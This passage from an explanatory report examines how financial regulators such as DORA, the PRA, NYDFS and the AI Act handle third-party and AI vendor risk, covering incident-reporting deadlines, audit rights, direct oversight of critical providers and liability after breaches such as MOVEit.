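An earlier draft from the European Supervisory Authorities included a separate article on monitoring the subcontracting chain. The Commission made them remove it because it went beyond what DORA authorised the standard to cover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission Rejects the RTS on Subcontracting Under DORA* (2025). The final text still calls it essential to identify the whole chain. The bank must have the staff and skills to monitor subcontracting risks, but in practice much of the information comes from the vendor.

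### Reporting an incident

Regulators set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but the deadlines start at different points and often don't bind the supplier.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firm to its supervisor | Four hours after classing an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it |
| US federal banking rule | Bank to its regulator | 36 hours after determining that a serious incident has occurred |
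| US federal banking rule | Service provider to its bank customers | As soon as possible, for serious disruptions of four hours or more |
| New York cybersecurity regulation | Financial firm to the state regulator | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
| HIPAA | Business associate to the hospital | Without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after discovery |

DORA's 24-hour deadline starts only when the bank learns of an incident, so a bank can meet it and still report a theft weeks after it happened. Only the contract can shorten that delay. It might require the vendor to call the bank's security desk within 24 hours of suspecting a breach, even if the vendor doesn't yet know whose data the intruder took. Vendors may resist, since early warnings are often wrong, but replacing one token after a false alarm does the bank much less harm than learning of a real breach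 two days late.

In March 2026 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, published PS7/26, its policy on incident and third-party reporting. From March 2027, firms will have to report serious operational incidents in a standard form and tell the regulator about their material third-party arrangements, including those that don't count as outsourcing. A subscription to a model provider could easily be one of these. The reports will help the regulator see which suppliers many firms share, much as the EU's registers do.

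The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products that contain software, recently placed new reporting obligations on suppliers themselves (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026). Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, starting with an early warning within 24 hours. The law mainly covers products, so it often won't apply to a vendor that only sells access to an online assistant.

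### New York's warning about a vendor flaw

On 11 August 2026, New York's Department of Financial Services wrote to the firms it supervises about an ongoing attack. Cooley's *NYDFS Issues Real-Time Alert on Software Exploitation* (2026) describes a known flaw in management software used by managed service providers and IT departments. The regulator told firms to find out immediately whether they or any of their suppliers used the software, check for signs of an intruder, confirm the fixes were in place, and identify any affected systems, credentials or data. Cooley calls the timing a notable change, since the department usually covers such events in a later bulletin.

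The description fits N-central, a remote management tool from N-able, although this is inferred from the dates and the type of product. N-able's *N‑central Security Update* (2026), published the day before the letter, explains that an attacker used a flaw to gain administrator access without logging in. The attacker then connected to the machines that N-central managed and set up a separate connection on them, which kept working after N-able's customers had revoked access to N-central. A bank that asked its provider only whether it had installed the update could have received a truthful yes while the intruder was still on the bank's machines.

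N-able released a first fix on 2 August and a second on 6 August, after finding a related way to break in. If this was the software in New York's letter, the warning came nine days after the first fix and would have most helped firms whose providers had not told them about the flaw. Pape (2026) reports in *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms* that the regulator later acknowledged that the flaw had affected some of the firms it oversees.

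Many banks would have struggled with the letter's first instruction. *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026), published two days after the letter, reports that many can't say what software their IT provider runs. A survey found that only 58% of community and midsize banks have a contractual right to audit that provider, so the rest can ask what it runs but have no right to check the answer.

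New York's Department of Financial Services had already advised firms in May to identify the third parties they depend on and to tell suppliers how they must handle security flaws. The advice was part of a notice on cyber risks from the most advanced AI models (summarised in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments*, 2026). A useful contract clause would give the provider a deadline, such as 48 hours to fix a flaw that attackers are exploiting, and require it to search for intruders as well as install the update. The notice also advises firms to validate suppliers' code. A small bank can scan a package and check its hash, but it can't review everything its managed service provider installs.

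### Audit rights and who can use them

For critical or important functions, DORA gives the bank and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" at the supplier. They can copy important documents on site, and the supplier must cooperate. The 2025 regulation gives the bank and its supervisor the same rights at subcontractors.

Enforcing these rights becomes harder further down the supply chain. The bank has a contract with the vendor but not with the inference provider, so it depends on the vendor having included these rights in its own contract with that provider. If the provider refuses to admit the auditors, the bank may be unable to enforce those rights directly, depending on the wording of the agreements and which country's law applies. The bank can put pressure on the vendor, and perhaps end its contract, but neither gives auditors access to the provider. The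 hospital starts with fewer rights than the bank, because HIPAA doesn't require it to monitor a supplier's safeguards and gives it no general right to inspect them.

Bargaining power also affects what a bank can get into a contract. A large bank can negotiate with a cloud company for months, while a small one usually gets standard terms and a deadline for accepting them. The largest cloud companies offer standard clauses for DORA because so many customers need them, but a young AI vendor may have no such clauses and no lawyer to write them. A small bank that can't get the clauses is supposed to find another vendor, but it has a strong incentive to classify the service as not critical instead. DORA has an exception that lets microenterprises, broadly firms with fewer than ten staff, agree to leave the audit to an independent company that the supplier appoints, but most small banks are too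 big to qualify.

Suppliers have a reasonable case against unlimited audits. If a cloud company has 2,000 financial customers and each sends auditors for three days a year, about 24 teams will be in its offices on an average working day, mostly asking the same questions. Engineers can't install updates while they are answering them. Each visitor may also see another customer's information, so the audits themselves create a small security risk.

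Under DORA, a bank sets the frequency and scope of its audits according to risk, and several banks can pool their audits so that one examination serves them all. If an audit would affect other customers' rights, the bank and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance. Supervisors also have to coordinate. Once the lead supervisor of a designated supplier has adopted its yearly plan, national authorities can take measures against that supplier only with the lead supervisor's agreement.

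Supervisors reply that a shared audit or a certificate can't replace the right to inspect. In the EU's register, an outside certificate doesn't count as an audit. The supervisors' position seems better for anything specific to one customer. A shared audit can establish whether a cloud company's buildings are secure, and there is little point in 2,000 banks each checking them. But it won't reveal that a software vendor stores one bank's token in a shared settings file. Banks could sensibly share audits of common facilities and spend the time they save on checks specific to them.

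Even a full audit can miss important risks. In FinTech Global's *How can firms manage risk beyond their own walls in 2026?*, Supradeep Appikonda of 4CRisk.ai describes some critical technical components as "near impossible to audit". His company sells compliance software, so he has an interest in finding older methods inadequate, but a model file with a backdoor is a good example of what he describes.

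### Direct oversight of large suppliers

The EU has started to supervise some suppliers directly, since individual banks can't easily inspect a company they all depend on. Under DORA, the three European Supervisory Authorities designate suppliers as critical after considering how much a supplier's failure would disrupt finance, how important the institutions that rely on it are, and how hard it would be to replace. They also count reliance through subcontractors.

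The European Supervisory Authorities published the list of 19 critical ICT third-party providers on 18 November 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as a mix of cloud companies, data centre operators, network providers and suppliers of specialised financial technology. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names several, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services.

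None of the 19 is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds, so supervisors can already examine some AI services. At a discussion of DORA in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that they expected dedicated AI developers to come under direct oversight, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reports this expectation. It is only a forecast, and it concerns companies that much of the financial sector uses. A small vendor would probably remain outside direct oversight, even if it held a token to every account at each of its bank customers.

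The lead supervisor of a designated company can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes, including to how the company installs security updates. Such recommendations are the obvious way to answer the call for action on patching that Clancy reports.

However, the supervisor cannot penalise a company for declining to follow a recommendation. It can impose a daily penalty if the company withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report on what it has done. The penalty can reach 1% of average daily worldwide turnover and run for up to six months. For a company with yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €1 million a day, or about €182 million over six months, which is half a per cent of its yearly turnover.

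If a company refuses to make a recommended change, supervisors can publicise the refusal. Their strongest measure, a last resort, is to order the company's bank customers to suspend or end their use of the service. Supervisors and cloud companies both know that such an order would be hard to use when many banks can't leave the service quickly.

Supervisors' powers are also limited outside the EU. A bank may use a designated company from outside the EU only if that company sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. If a supervisor needs to inspect premises outside the EU, either the company or the host country's authorities can refuse. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list of designated companies includes some EU subsidiaries.

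Britain has a separate regime for critical third parties, with rules in force since January 2025. The Treasury designates the companies, and the financial regulators oversee the services those companies provide to the financial sector. Designated companies must test their resilience and report serious incidents to the regulators and to affected customers. The regulators can publicly censure a company or restrict its work for financial firms. The British list has only the four cloud companies mentioned earlier, and no specialist AI developer.

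In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 allows federal regulators to examine companies that perform certain services for banks. That power covers many ordinary technology suppliers, and there is no public list of critical ones.

### Rules written for AI

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring protection against the attacks on models described earlier. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems to guard against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 25 requires a developer and the companies that supply its models, tools or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply.

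These duties would help a bank buying a credit-scoring system, because the vendor could no longer easily claim that its own supplier refuses to answer questions. Publishers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models don't have to sign such agreements, so the developers of a package like LiteLLM would usually have no duties to the vendor under Article 25.

The duties also cover fewer systems than a bank might expect. Assessing a person's creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance are high-risk uses. Financial fraud detection is exempt from the credit-scoring category, and an assistant that explains declined card payments would normally not be high-risk.

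The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 moved the start date for uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest. A bank that wants protection against poisoned models in 2026 therefore has to write it into the contract.

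In February 2026, the US Treasury released a voluntary risk management framework for AI in finance, adapted from a general framework by NIST, the government's standards institute. A bank can use it to decide what to ask a vendor, but the framework does not require the vendor to answer.

The rules for medical devices are stricter and apply to the manufacturer. Since 2023, a manufacturer seeking American approval for a device that can connect to the internet has had to give the Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials and a plan for dealing with security flaws. The agency can also approve a plan for future changes to an AI device, which lets the manufacturer update the model within the plan's limits. Significant changes outside those limits need a new review. Banks have no comparable protection when an inference provider suddenly replaces a model. But hospitals also buy a lot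 of AI that isn't a medical device, including most programs that draft doctors' notes, and none of these rules apply to it.

### Who pays after a breach

Financial regulators usually penalise the firm they supervise, because they have no power over its supplier. On 30 April 2026, New York announced a $2.25 million settlement with two Delta Dental insurance companies over the 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The attackers used a flaw that its maker, Progress Software, had not yet fixed. Pillsbury (2026) describes what happened at the insurers:

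| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 to 30 May 2023 | Attackers copy files from the MOVEit servers |
| 1 June 2023 | Progress announces the flaw, and an affiliate that runs the insurers' security installs the fix the same day |
| 6 July 2023 | The affiliate confirms the theft |
| 27 November 2023 | The affiliate puts the number of stolen files at about 60,000 |
| 15 December 2023 | The insurers notify New York's regulator |
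| March 2024 | The insurers notify the people affected |

Installing the fix on the first day could not have prevented the theft, which was already over. The regulator penalised the insurers because they took 162 days to report the theft after confirming it, although the rule allows 72 hours. It also penalised them because their written plans didn't properly cover reporting to regulators, and because someone had extended or switched off the automatic deletion of old files on the servers, which left more for the attackers to steal. The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings.

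The fine was therefore for the insurers' own decisions, not for a supplier's mistake. Progress was responsible for the flaw, but the insurers decided how long to keep the files and when to make the call. The case also shows that regulators can enforce the advice to keep less data, which might otherwise seem optional. Relying on an affiliate for security gave the insurers no defence.

New York's action against OneMain, a lender, comes closer to punishing a company for its supplier's error. American Banker reports that a payment vendor gave some OneMain customers access to other customers' private information because it had not deleted old account numbers before reusing them.

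The Delta Dental settlement bars the companies from recovering the penalty through insurance or an indemnity (another company's promise to cover a loss), so they can't pass the fine to a supplier, whatever their contracts say. A firm can still try to recover other costs from a supplier, such as notifying customers and hiring investigators, but suppliers often cap what they will pay. If the invented bank pays its vendor €100,000 a year and the contract limits liability to one year's fees, the bank would bear at least €2.9 million of the cost of a €3 million breach.

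The bank could negotiate a higher liability cap for data breaches, as large customers often do. It should also check that the vendor could pay. A promise of €10 million from a start-up with €2 million in cash is worth little unless an insurer backs it. A serious breach could also bring claims from all the vendor's customers in the same month.
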